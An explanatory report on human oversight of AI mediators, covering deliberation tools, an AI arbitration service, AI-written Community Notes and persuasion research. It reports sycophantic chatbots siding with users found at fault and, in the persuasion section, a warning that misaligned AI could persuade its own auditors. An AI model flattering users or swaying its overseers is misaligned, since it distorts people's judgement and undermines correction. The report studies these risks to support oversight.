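# Human Oversight of AI Systems That Mediate Disputes and Shape Public Understanding

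## What AI mediation is and where people can intervene

AI mediation is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system between people, or between people and information, to summarise, select, word or propose what they then consider. For example, five people in the United Kingdom might disagree about whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately writes a short paragraph giving a position and some reasons. An AI system uses the five paragraphs to draft a statement of what the group has in common. The five people never talk to one another. They read the draft, criticise it in writing, receive a revised version and say which of the two they prefer.

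Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested this procedure in experiments with more than 5,000 UK residents, on questions that included the voting age. The participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but software still did much of what a human mediator would normally do (grouping opinions, selecting which reasons to mention and phrasing a compromise). Human oversight refers to the arrangements that let people understand, correct, stop or refuse an AI system's work.

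### Four forms of AI mediation

People who settle disputes for a living use "mediation" more narrowly, for just one of four kinds of work that AI systems now do or help with.

Facilitation means running a discussion by sharing out speaking time, keeping people on topic and drawing in quiet participants. Stanford University's online platform for deliberative polls has used an automated moderator to do this. In these polls, a representative sample of the public answers a survey before and after studying and discussing an issue. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) treats facilitation as separate from drafting shared statements, and a group could well use software for one and a person for the other.

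Mediation in the narrow sense means helping parties towards an agreement they remain free to refuse. Human mediators often work by caucus, meeting each party privately before proposing anything. The voting-age procedure uses the same format.

Arbitration means deciding a dispute for the parties. They agree to accept a ruling, called an award, which binds them even if they dislike it.

Information mediation means selecting, summarising or correcting what the public reads, as when an AI summarises the news or a correction appears under a social media post. It may involve no dispute between named parties, and most of the people affected never asked for the service.

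These forms of mediation differ in what people can do about a bad output. A participant who dislikes a shared statement can vote against it. The losing side in an arbitration has far fewer options, because the award stands unless someone with authority reopens it. A reader of a summary is in some ways worse off than either, because they usually do not know what was left out and so have nothing specific to object to.

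An AI mediator is any system that does some of this work. It makes proposals but does not bind anyone by itself. An outcome becomes binding only when a person or an institution makes it so, even with a product called the AI Arbitrator.

Three systems cover most of this area. One is the Habermas Machine, the system used in the voting-age example, which Google DeepMind researchers built. It consists of large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that can produce and analyse it. Its makers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

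The AI Arbitrator belongs to the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that has administered disputes since 1926. The system analyses both sides' documents and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, edits and issues. The service opened in November 2025 for construction disputes and, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page, now takes commercial cases too.

Community Notes is a programme on the social network X in which volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts. X publishes a note once enough volunteers who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. Since late 2025, AI accounts have also written notes, and the same human raters assess them.

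### One statement from start to finish

A person could change what happens to the statement on the voting age at six points. The first is when somebody sets the aim, before anyone has written an opinion. The DeepMind researchers chose to maximise the group's approval ratings, which is a reasonable aim. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues also describe a statement that records what a group agrees on and where it still disagrees, as an agenda for later talks. The first aim favours wording that all five people can accept, while the second would include their disagreement about the maturity of 16-year-olds. Tessler and colleagues also warn that a system built to win endorsement might produce short, bland statements in very large groups.

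Next, someone chooses the data and the instructions, including the questions people are asked. The researchers had an LLM generate candidate questions from a small set of examples, then vetted them and kept about 5,500. They trained the Habermas Machine on responses from UK residents recruited online, among whom people over 65 were underrepresented. That could matter for a question about the voting age, because a system that has seen few older people's opinions may be worse at predicting which wording they would accept. The researchers found that the system did equally well with a representative sample, although the 2026 paper still calls for tests on particular subgroups. The AI Arbitrator was trained on past construction awards and then refined with examples labelled by experts, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only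 Construction Cases* (2025). Its training data therefore reflects whatever habits past arbitrators had.

Once the system has written a draft, someone can check it. In the experiment, the five participants did this by writing criticisms. But because they had written their opinions in private, each could judge only whether the draft fairly represented their own. A human facilitator with access to all five opinions could check the draft against each of them. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a facilitator might edit the system's drafts before the group sees them, though they also allow for the system to work alone where no facilitator is available. At the AAA, the parties verify the AI system's summaries of their claims and comment on its summaries of the case, but only the human arbitrator sees its analysis of the key issues and the draft award.

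Approving a statement for release is a separate step from checking its draft. In the experiment, the group gave the approval. Its members' rankings picked the winning statement in each round, and at the end they chose between the first winner and the revised one. They could give both a low rating, but they were not asked whether to have a statement at all. In an arbitration, one named person signs the award. On Community Notes, a note's release depends on the ratings of many volunteers, none of whom is individually responsible for it.

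After release, an affected person may want to challenge the result. This mattered little in the experiment, since the statements had no force outside it. But if a town council quoted such a statement as the view of its residents, a resident whose objection had been left out would need to be able to complain to someone with the power to reopen the matter. Factual errors may also need correcting after release. The Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI account on Community Notes that wrongly disputed the date of a video of the "No Kings" protests and later posted a correction with a screenshot of the mistaken note. By then, people may have read the first note and may never have seen the correction.

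The last point where people can intervene is the audit, when someone checks many statements for patterns that no single statement would reveal, such as a lean towards the majority or towards people who write well. An audit is worth doing because it can lead people to revise the system's original aim or improve its data. A new aim affects every group that uses the system afterwards, while a change to a draft affects only one.

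### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Writers on AI governance use three stock phrases for a person's role in such a process. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, try to match each to a level of risk. A human in the loop takes part in individual decisions and confirms or corrects what the system produces. A human on the loop supervises a system that runs by itself and steps in when something looks wrong or when the system flags a case it cannot handle. A human in command has authority over the system's objectives, and so over whether to use it at all.

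In practice the phrases overlap. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate command with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial. Their example of a human in the loop is a researcher who reviews the system's selection of trial participants. It is hard to see much difference between the two, but the distinction is still worth keeping because a person can easily hold one position without the other.

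The AAA, for instance, accurately calls its process "human-in-the-loop", because a human arbitrator reviews every draft award. But the organisation decides what the system learned from and how it frames an issue, and reviewing drafts gives the arbitrator no say in either. The parties have a small share of command, because the case goes ahead in the traditional way unless both opt in. Volunteer raters on Community Notes are also in the loop, because a note stays hidden until enough of them have judged it. A facilitator who watched twenty online groups at once, let the AI statements go out and intervened only when a group complained would be on the loop.

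### Item review and system review

Oversight also differs in what people check. In item review, a person checks one output, such as a note or a draft award, before or after it takes effect. In system review, people check patterns across many outputs, along with the system's aims, instructions and data.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives most weight to checks made while a system is running, because a person can then still stop an output before it harms anyone. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. This emphasis leaves much to the people who work on the system before and after it runs, and Community Notes shows why that matters.

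The R Street Institute, an American think tank, examined X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026. Its *AI Writers on Community Notes* counts 31,464 notes by AI accounts, about 7.4 per cent of all notes. All of them classified the post as misleading, compared with 82.4 per cent of human notes. This is probably because X's interface for AI writers offers no way to mark a post as "not misleading". Finding this pattern required the whole dataset. Even a careful volunteer could not have discovered it from a single note, because that note might be correct.

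System review, in turn, can miss errors in individual cases. An audit might find that an arbitration system treats contractors and property owners equally well on average, even though one contractor lost because the draft award left out an invoice. Only a person who reads that case can correct the mistake. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Green, who argued in 2022 that people are unable to perform the oversight that policies expect of them, that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty government algorithms, and that institutional oversight should become the main safeguard instead. This is a serious objection to relying on item review alone, but less clearly an objection to using it at all, particularly where a single mistake can cost someone a great deal of money.

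### Why oversight is difficult here

One argument for automating mediation is that the alternatives can be slow. Tessler and colleagues cite the American consultation on who should receive donated kidneys, which took 20 years, though patients and doctors widely praised it. The Habermas Machine drafts a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, and it could in principle consider far more opinions than a person could.

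Cost is the other attraction. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent, with cases finishing 20 to 25 per cent faster. These figures look more like estimates from testing than results from finished cases. Very similar ones appeared in the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* in October 2025, before the service opened, and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the system had not produced its first award as of March 2026. On Community Notes, at least the growth in volume is documented. R Street found that AI accounts wrote 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026.

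Human attention does not grow at that rate. Most notes on X, whoever wrote them, never get enough ratings for a verdict. Arbitrators face a similar problem. An arbitrator who reads mainly the draft sees the case as the draft presents it, but rereading every document uses up much of the time the system saved. The EDPS cautions that adding a person to an automated process does not by itself improve outcomes, and that a system's suggestions can narrow the choices a person sees even when the final decision is formally theirs.

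Errors of wording and selection make this harder because they can't be checked the way arithmetic can. If a system adds up a builder's invoices wrongly, anyone with the invoices can redo the sum. But suppose three of the five people in the voting-age group favour the change and two oppose it because they think 16-year-olds are too easily influenced by their parents. A statement that the group "broadly supports lowering the voting age, provided schools teach more about politics" might contain nothing plainly false, yet it replaces the minority's reason with a milder concern. Information mediation can hide even more, because a reader who sees no note under a post cannot tell whether the post is accurate or a correction is still waiting for ratings.

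With five opinions, a careful checker can find the omission in a couple of minutes. Participants in the 2024 experiments wrote an average of about 65 words, so a thousand of them would write about 65,000, roughly the length of a book. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it is already hard to evaluate a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions, or even to be sure that the system did not invent some of the views in it. They propose splitting a thousand residents among 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would draft a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. People could inspect any of the 111 statements, each based on only ten texts.

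This would make checking much more manageable, but it would not remove the problem of selection. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents object to the lower voting age for the same reason, and each sits at a different table. If every table's statement left out that objection, each could still look like a fair summary to anyone who inspected it, but an argument made by a tenth of the residents would never reach the second round.

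## How an AI mediator changes agreement and belief

An AI system can draft a shared statement on the voting age, suggest a compromise or give an opinion about a quarrel. None of these binds anyone, but reading them may change what people think. Researchers have measured such changes in small groups discussing politics, two-party disputes and private conversations with chatbots. The Habermas Machine is the best place to start because its makers tested a complete system on thousands of people and many later researchers have built on it.

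### How the Habermas Machine chooses a statement

The system has two parts, both adapted from Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind language model. The first drafts many candidate statements (32, for example) that combine the five opinions on the voting age in different ways. The second is a reward model, which is trained to score text. It uses each participant's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each candidate. The system then ranks the candidates for each participant based on these predictions and uses the five rankings as ballots in a simulated election.

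The mediator counts the ballots with a ranked-choice rule, such as the Schulze method, which compares the candidate statements in pairs. The rule satisfies independence of clones, meaning that near-copies of a statement cannot split the vote and let a less popular one win. This matters because a language model asked for 32 drafts will often write several that are almost the same.

No person has voted yet. The system then applies the same rule to the participants' real rankings. It writes the revision from the original opinions, the winning statement and the criticisms. One question takes about 15 minutes.

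Tessler and colleagues tested versions of the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. Because the ballots are predicted, they can misrepresent a participant's view without anyone noticing. Language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a more radical form of delegation, in which AI representatives deliberate in people's place.

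### What happened to the groups

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained the mediators and offered them a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI system's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent.

This advantage is real but not large, and the human mediators were amateurs. The AI system's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, and people tended to rate longer statements more highly. But the difference in endorsement remained after the researchers controlled for length.

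A separate panel of 155 raters judged the AI system's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. But they saw no significant difference in whether a statement fairly summarised the opinions or included the minority's view. Those two qualities matter most to someone worried about what a mediator leaves out, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either kind of mediator on them.

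In the main experiments, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, the system revised its first statement using each group's criticisms, and people preferred the revision between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. To test whether this was simply because they had put more work into it, the researchers ran another 50 groups, comparing revisions that used the group's criticisms with statements the system had written without them. Participants still preferred the revisions, so a few sentences from ordinary participants can improve an AI mediator's output by the participants' own standards.

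People's opinions changed too. The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the share of members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. In another 75 groups, members read one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change.

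The convergence may come from the mediation rather than the AI. An exploratory analysis found a similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the AI system's. Perhaps people move closer together whenever they are shown a decent compromise, whoever wrote it.

Participants reported no change of view in 60 per cent of rounds. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of what they now thought. Some may have found the group statement better written. Others had probably adopted parts of it without noticing, or without counting that as a change of mind.

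The statements revised after criticism gave minority opinions more than proportional weight, but people's own opinions shifted somewhat more towards the majority. The researchers used a language model to place each text on a scale from agreeing to disagreeing with the position under discussion. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

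The researchers found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far its members moved towards the majority. This is evidence against the idea that the system simply wore the minority down. However, a statement's position on a line between majority and minority views is a poor guide to which reasons it includes. For example, a statement about the voting age could give the two opponents' views more than proportional weight and still omit their worry about parental influence.

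The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly sessions in 2023, every group discussed the same nine questions. On five of them, opinion moved in the same direction across groups that had never met. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change.

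Opinions may have shifted because people who reason together tend to reach similar conclusions, or because all the groups were reading text from the same system. The researchers found no link between the lean of the statements and the shifts in opinion, which favours the first explanation, though a check of this size could miss a small effect. Participants also had no expert testimony. As *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, the Habermas Machine does not inform anyone, so a separate system would have to do that.

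According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that a system which optimises for consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, because he never proposed steering discussion towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement that records a disagreement if they think the process was fair. That is true, but the system will choose such a statement only when it predicts that people will prefer it to a vaguer one.

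### The voting rule is a value choice

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports an argument by Palomo Hernández that the method of combining opinions implies a view of what deliberation is for. Suppose, for example, that statement A proposes lowering the voting age to 16 for all elections, and statement B proposes lowering it for local elections only, with a review after five years. Five participants score each statement out of ten.

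| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| Statement B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 34 | 6 |

Four of the five people rank A above B, so a majority ranking picks A. So does the Schulze method, which amounts to a majority vote when there are only two candidates. Adding up the scores also gives A. But a rule that protects the least satisfied person picks B, because B's lowest score is 6 and A's is 1. Such a rule is often called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements partly by how they treat the worst-off. The choice of rule therefore determines which policy the group has "agreed" on, even though everyone's opinions stay the same.

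Each rule has a drawback. Majority ranking issues a statement on behalf of five people even though one of them strongly dislikes it. The Rawlsian rule gives four people something they like less, and it rewards exaggeration, since a person who only mildly prefers B can get it by claiming to hate A. Adding up scores also rewards exaggeration. If Person 5 raises the score for B from 6 to 10, B wins by 38 to 37. Tessler and colleagues mention this risk when discussing a 2022 predecessor of the Habermas Machine, which combined scores instead of rankings.

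In the 2024 experiments, the developers chose the rule for weighing objections, which was reasonable for research. It would be much less reasonable for them to choose it if a town council used the system to report what its residents want, because the residents, not a software company, have the standing to decide how much one resident's objection should count. But once the statements exist, residents can work out which rule favours their side.

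It is probably fairest for the body that convenes the discussion to choose the rule before anyone writes an opinion, publish its reasons and let participants object. The right rule depends on the purpose. Majority ranking suits a council that wants to know which version most residents support. Protecting the least satisfied person makes more sense for a text that everyone should be able to accept, such as an agreement between neighbours.

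A convenor can also have an interest in the outcome. A council that favours a lower voting age might choose majority ranking because it expects supporters to turn up. One safeguard would be to publish the winner under both rules, which would take little extra work because the reward model already produces the predictions used in both. This would show whether the choice of rule changed the winning statement, which readers should know before treating a statement as the group's view.

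### AI mediators in two-party disputes

Two experiments from 2026 tested AI mediators in disputes between two parties. In these disputes, somebody wants a refund or an apology and people get angry, whereas members of a discussion group can usually leave without losing anything.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) used a role-play about a basketball jersey bought online. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong one, the seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. The researchers recruited 164 people to play the seller: 55 had an AI mediator, 50 had a human mediator recruited from the same online platform as the sellers, and 59 had no mediator. The buyer was always an AI system, which the sellers learned only afterwards. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most and could step in after any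 message.

By the study's measure, the AI mediator calmed people down. On a scale from zero to one, the sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before its messages to 0.18 just after them. It did not fall significantly with human mediators or without a mediator. However, another AI model scored the emotions, and its ratings matched human ratings only moderately for anger and not at all for fear.

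The evidence on outcomes is weaker. Disputes ended without agreement 47 per cent of the time with the AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human one, but these differences could easily be due to chance. When the two sides cared about different things, and so had more to gain from a trade, the AI mediator seemed to help them find better deals than the human mediators did, though that result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

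The AI mediator also suggested trade-offs more often, at 38 per cent of its opportunities compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. Its suggestions were specific, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping, while a typical human mediator just told both sides that they would have to compromise. Specific proposals help people who are stuck, but they also give the mediator much more say over the terms. Hale and Gratch warn that an AI mediator must not impose a solution on the parties, and frequent, specific proposals could come close to doing that when one party is tired or unsure.

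The buyer in the experiment was an AI, which may not get angry or give in the way a person would. The human mediators were novices, so the experiment did not test how the system compares with a professional.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) did use professional mediators, though for the smaller task of pre-mediation, the private conversation in which a mediator prepares one party before the sides meet. Thirty-eight students imagined a conflict with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty spent eight to ten minutes preparing with an AI system, and 18 spent the same time with a professional.

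Both groups trusted the mediator more afterwards and were more confident of a good outcome. The AI system was also better at guessing what the students cared about, with errors about a third smaller. But 36.6 per cent of its messages contained affirming content, compared with 18.9 per cent of the human mediators', and some students complained that it was too positive. Students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI system, but less important after talking to a human mediator. The human mediators' effect is closer to what preparation for a compromise should achieve.

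Bergen and Kraus then told the system to affirm less and to challenge vague answers. With 22 more students, the rate of affirmation fell to 16.8 per cent, and the rise in trust was no longer statistically significant. The sample was small, so this may mean little, but students may also have trusted the system less when it agreed with them less often. Their roommates were fictional and no one went on to negotiate, so the study cannot show whether either version leads to better agreements.

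In the first version, a second AI module reviewed every message before the student saw it and rejected only 2.6 per cent. A single encouraging remark is usually harmless, and the researchers noticed the excess only when they counted such remarks across whole conversations. Human reviewers have the same weakness when they check items one at a time.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

A person who wants advice about a quarrel may describe it to a chatbot instead of looking for a mediator. The chatbot is then in a mediator's position, but it has only one side's account, and the other person doesn't know it is involved.

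Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter their users too much. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. The models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

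A neutral adviser seems unlikely to side with the writer half the time when so many readers agreed that the writer was in the wrong. Still, a forum vote doesn't settle what is right, and forum members might be harsher than a thoughtful friend.

The researchers then ran two experiments on the effects. In one, 804 people read an invented conflict and an AI response that either backed the person in the story or disagreed with them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set up some of the chatbots to be sycophantic about as often as commercial products are, and others not to be sycophantic.

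People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot about their own conflict rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10 per cent less willing to repair things, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The effects were larger for the invented conflicts. An exploratory analysis suggests the effects arose partly because the sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

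These experiments compared one chatbot with another, so they do not show that a person would have done better by asking a friend or nobody. They also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. Still, the comparison between chatbots is the relevant one for a developer deciding how much the system should agree with people.

Developers have an incentive to make chatbots sycophantic. Participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. If a company trains its models on what users like, the models will become more likely to tell users they are right. Cheng and colleagues say this is one reason sycophancy may get worse without anyone intending it. For oversight, this means user satisfaction is a poor test of whether a mediator is doing its job.

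### Informing, persuading and manipulating

So far, "influence" has covered several things that most people would judge differently. Informing someone means giving them accurate, relevant material and letting them draw their own conclusion. Persuading them means arguing for a particular conclusion with reasons they can examine. Manipulating them means getting them to a conclusion by bypassing their judgement, for example with false claims, a hidden purpose or an appeal to their wish for approval.

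Suppose Person 5 opposes a lower voting age because parents might pressure their children. A chatbot could inform Person 5 that Austria has let 16-year-olds vote since 2007. It could persuade by arguing that Austria's experience should ease the worry about parents. It would be manipulating Person 5 if it claimed that the other four participants found the objection embarrassing when none of them had said so. A rough test is whether the person would still be influenced after finding out how the influence worked. Person 5 could learn why the chatbot mentioned Austria and still find the example useful, but would no longer be swayed by the others' embarrassment after learning that the chatbot had invented it.

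The test is hard to apply to an AI mediator for two reasons. First, a system can mislead using only true statements, for example by mentioning every country where a lower voting age went well and none where it didn't. Each statement would count as informing even though the selection would not. Second, people usually reserve the word "manipulation" for something done on purpose, but a sycophantic chatbot may have no such purpose, and its developer may never have wanted it to flatter anyone. It therefore makes more sense to look at the method and its effect than to look for a motive.

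How a system presents other people's views also matters. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring that would win broad support. An AI model predicted how 90 people, previously interviewed by an AI, would react to each draft. Some students could see only how predicted support changed, while others could also listen to recordings of the interviewees explaining their experiences and reasons.

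The students who heard the reasons reported understanding other perspectives better, and their drafts acknowledged more viewpoints. The sample was small and the improved understanding was self-reported, but the study suggests that a mediator can inform people better by passing on the reasons behind a disagreement than by reporting how many people are on each side. A student who sees only the numbers learns which wording is popular, which is more useful to a campaign manager than to a citizen.

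### How persuasive AI systems have become

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Earlier research had found that chatbots could change voters' preferences and talk people into or out of conspiracy theories, but it had not shown whether chatbots could beat skilled persuaders who have a strong incentive to win.

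In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader shifted ratings on average, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems shifted them.

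| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI system beat the debaters even though they included four world champions, voted on which positions to argue for, and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the system and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which was too little to rule out chance.

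The AI system lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at a human pace and length. Normally it replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The restriction reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, those who made more such claims tended to change more minds.

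Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the volume of information explains much of the AI systems' advantage. Volume probably does not explain all of it, because even the slowed-down system only tied with a coached debater despite making more than twice as many claims.

Accuracy mattered much less. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but the people talking to them apparently couldn't tell which kind they had.

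A fourth experiment tested whether this affects what people do. Participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI system by about 21 pence. People may give away a small bonus more readily than their own savings, however.

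Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

The results show what AI systems can do when told to persuade people in a paid study who stay for the whole conversation. An AI mediator normally has instructions to be neutral, which is an important difference. But the systems in these experiments included general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT, and Hale and Gratch built their mediator from models of the same general kind. Much of the difference between a mediator and an advocate therefore lies in their instructions, which the people in the conversation usually can't read.

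### Does influence alone justify oversight?

The experiments support a case for overseeing AI mediators even when they make no decisions and people are free to ignore what they say. The mediators change what people believe and are willing to do, and the people affected cannot reliably tell when the change rests on something false or missing. A single system can affect a great many people in the same way, and a few companies control the systems. Someone other than the company that supplies a system should therefore be able to check and correct its influence.

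One objection to supervising AI mediators is that people have always influenced one another. Human mediators steer parties towards a deal, editors decide what the public reads, and canvassers change minds, yet few people think that each of their conversations needs a supervisor.

Influence on opinion is not new. Human canvassers moved opinion by almost seven points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and groups also converged around good statements from human mediators. The AI systems were more persuasive, but only by degree, and most of the difference disappeared within months. The case for oversight would be fairly weak if it rested only on the size of the effect from one conversation.

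But the people in the comparison also work under oversight. Professional mediators have codes of conduct that require neutrality and respect for the parties' own choices. Editors answer to their publishers and can be sued for libel, and charities are accountable for what their canvassers say. The comparison is therefore a reason to hold AI mediators to similar standards rather than leave them without oversight.

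The claim that people can't detect bad influence from AI is also at least partly true of influence from other people. Participants in the persuasion experiments were poor at noticing false claims whether they came from a person or from software. But software gave them more to check. A listener could verify a debater's three or four factual claims in an evening, while almost nobody would try to verify 37 claims from a 15-minute chat. Sycophancy is even harder to notice, because users would have to suspect a response they find pleasant and helpful.

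AI mediators differ most clearly from human mediators in how many disputes a single bias can affect. A human mediator who tends to favour confident speakers affects only their own cases, and another mediator will have different habits. But Cheng and colleagues found a high average rate of sycophancy across 11 AI models from several companies, so switching products might not help.

Editors are a better comparison, since a newspaper can also influence millions of people. But everyone who buys the paper sees the same front page, and rivals can attack it, whereas chatbot conversations are private and each one is different. If a model described one side of a political question a little more warmly in a million separate conversations, no single user could notice. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a company could tilt public debate by deciding which positions its models will argue for,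 but they note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

The most serious objection to opening this kind of influence to outside correction concerns free speech. An office with the power to correct what chatbots tell people about politics would itself have great influence over public opinion, and it could be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. This is a good reason to limit what overseers may do. They could check whether a system's claims are accurate, whether it treats the parties alike and whether it follows its published instructions, without judging which political conclusions people should reach.

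On balance, influence alone is a strong reason for system review, because the worrying patterns show up only across many conversations. It is a much weaker reason for item review. Having a stranger read every private chat about a quarrel would be intrusive, and the reader would probably find little wrong with most messages. A person should check the individual output when more depends on it, for example when a council is about to quote a statement as the view of its residents, or when a party is about to sign away a claim based on an AI mediator's suggestion.

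An AI mediator can also influence the people who oversee it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit them. Even if a mediator has no such objective, an overseer who asks it to explain its draft will get a quick, fluent answer full of factual claims, some of which may be wrong.

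## What a human overseer must be able to know and do

Suppose a town council uses a system like the Habermas Machine to draft statements on the voting age for groups of five residents. A facilitator who works for the council reads and approves every draft before the council publishes it. Whether her review protects anyone depends on what she knows, what she can change and what she is trying to achieve.

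### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derives four conditions from it. A person can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it (causal power), and if the person knows about that action (epistemic access), can carry it out (self-control) and wants to (fitting intentions).

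Causal power means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The facilitator has it if she can edit a statement, send it back or withhold it, but not if the council publishes every draft on Friday whatever she says. Sterz and colleagues call choices that have no effect "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well. The facilitator needs the five original opinions as well as the draft to notice that the draft has left out two members' worry about parental influence. She can do her job without knowing how the reward model works.

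Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and follow it through, which in practice often depends on attention. Sterz and colleagues describe a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that almost anyone's mind would wander. A facilitator reading her eightieth bland statement of the afternoon is likely to lose focus for the same reason, and whoever set her workload is mainly responsible.

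An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks that the role exists to reduce. A facilitator whose manager judges her by how many groups reach agreement has a reason to let through a statement that overstates how much a group agrees. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one person has to prevent unfairness and also recruit the candidates who look best on paper.

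On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. This helps show when blame is unfair. If the council never gave the facilitator the original opinions, she was not responsible for missing the objection, even though she approved the statement. Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight at Oxford, discusses this problem on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface*. He uses Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a worker who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

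The four conditions are deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is enough, since a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different amounts. They also describe what an overseer has more than what she achieves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely or less severe. It makes sense to use both approaches. A facilitator could have every opinion in front of her, plenty of time and good intentions, and still miss half the omissions. The council would learn this only by measuring her results, and the four conditions would then help it work out why she missed them.

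### First-degree and second-degree overseers

Laux also separates overseers by when they can act. First-degree overseers can change the original decision, while second-degree overseers can only correct or reverse it afterwards. The facilitator is a first-degree overseer because no statement goes out without her approval. A council officer who handles complaints about published statements and an auditor who examines a year's worth of statements are both second-degree overseers.

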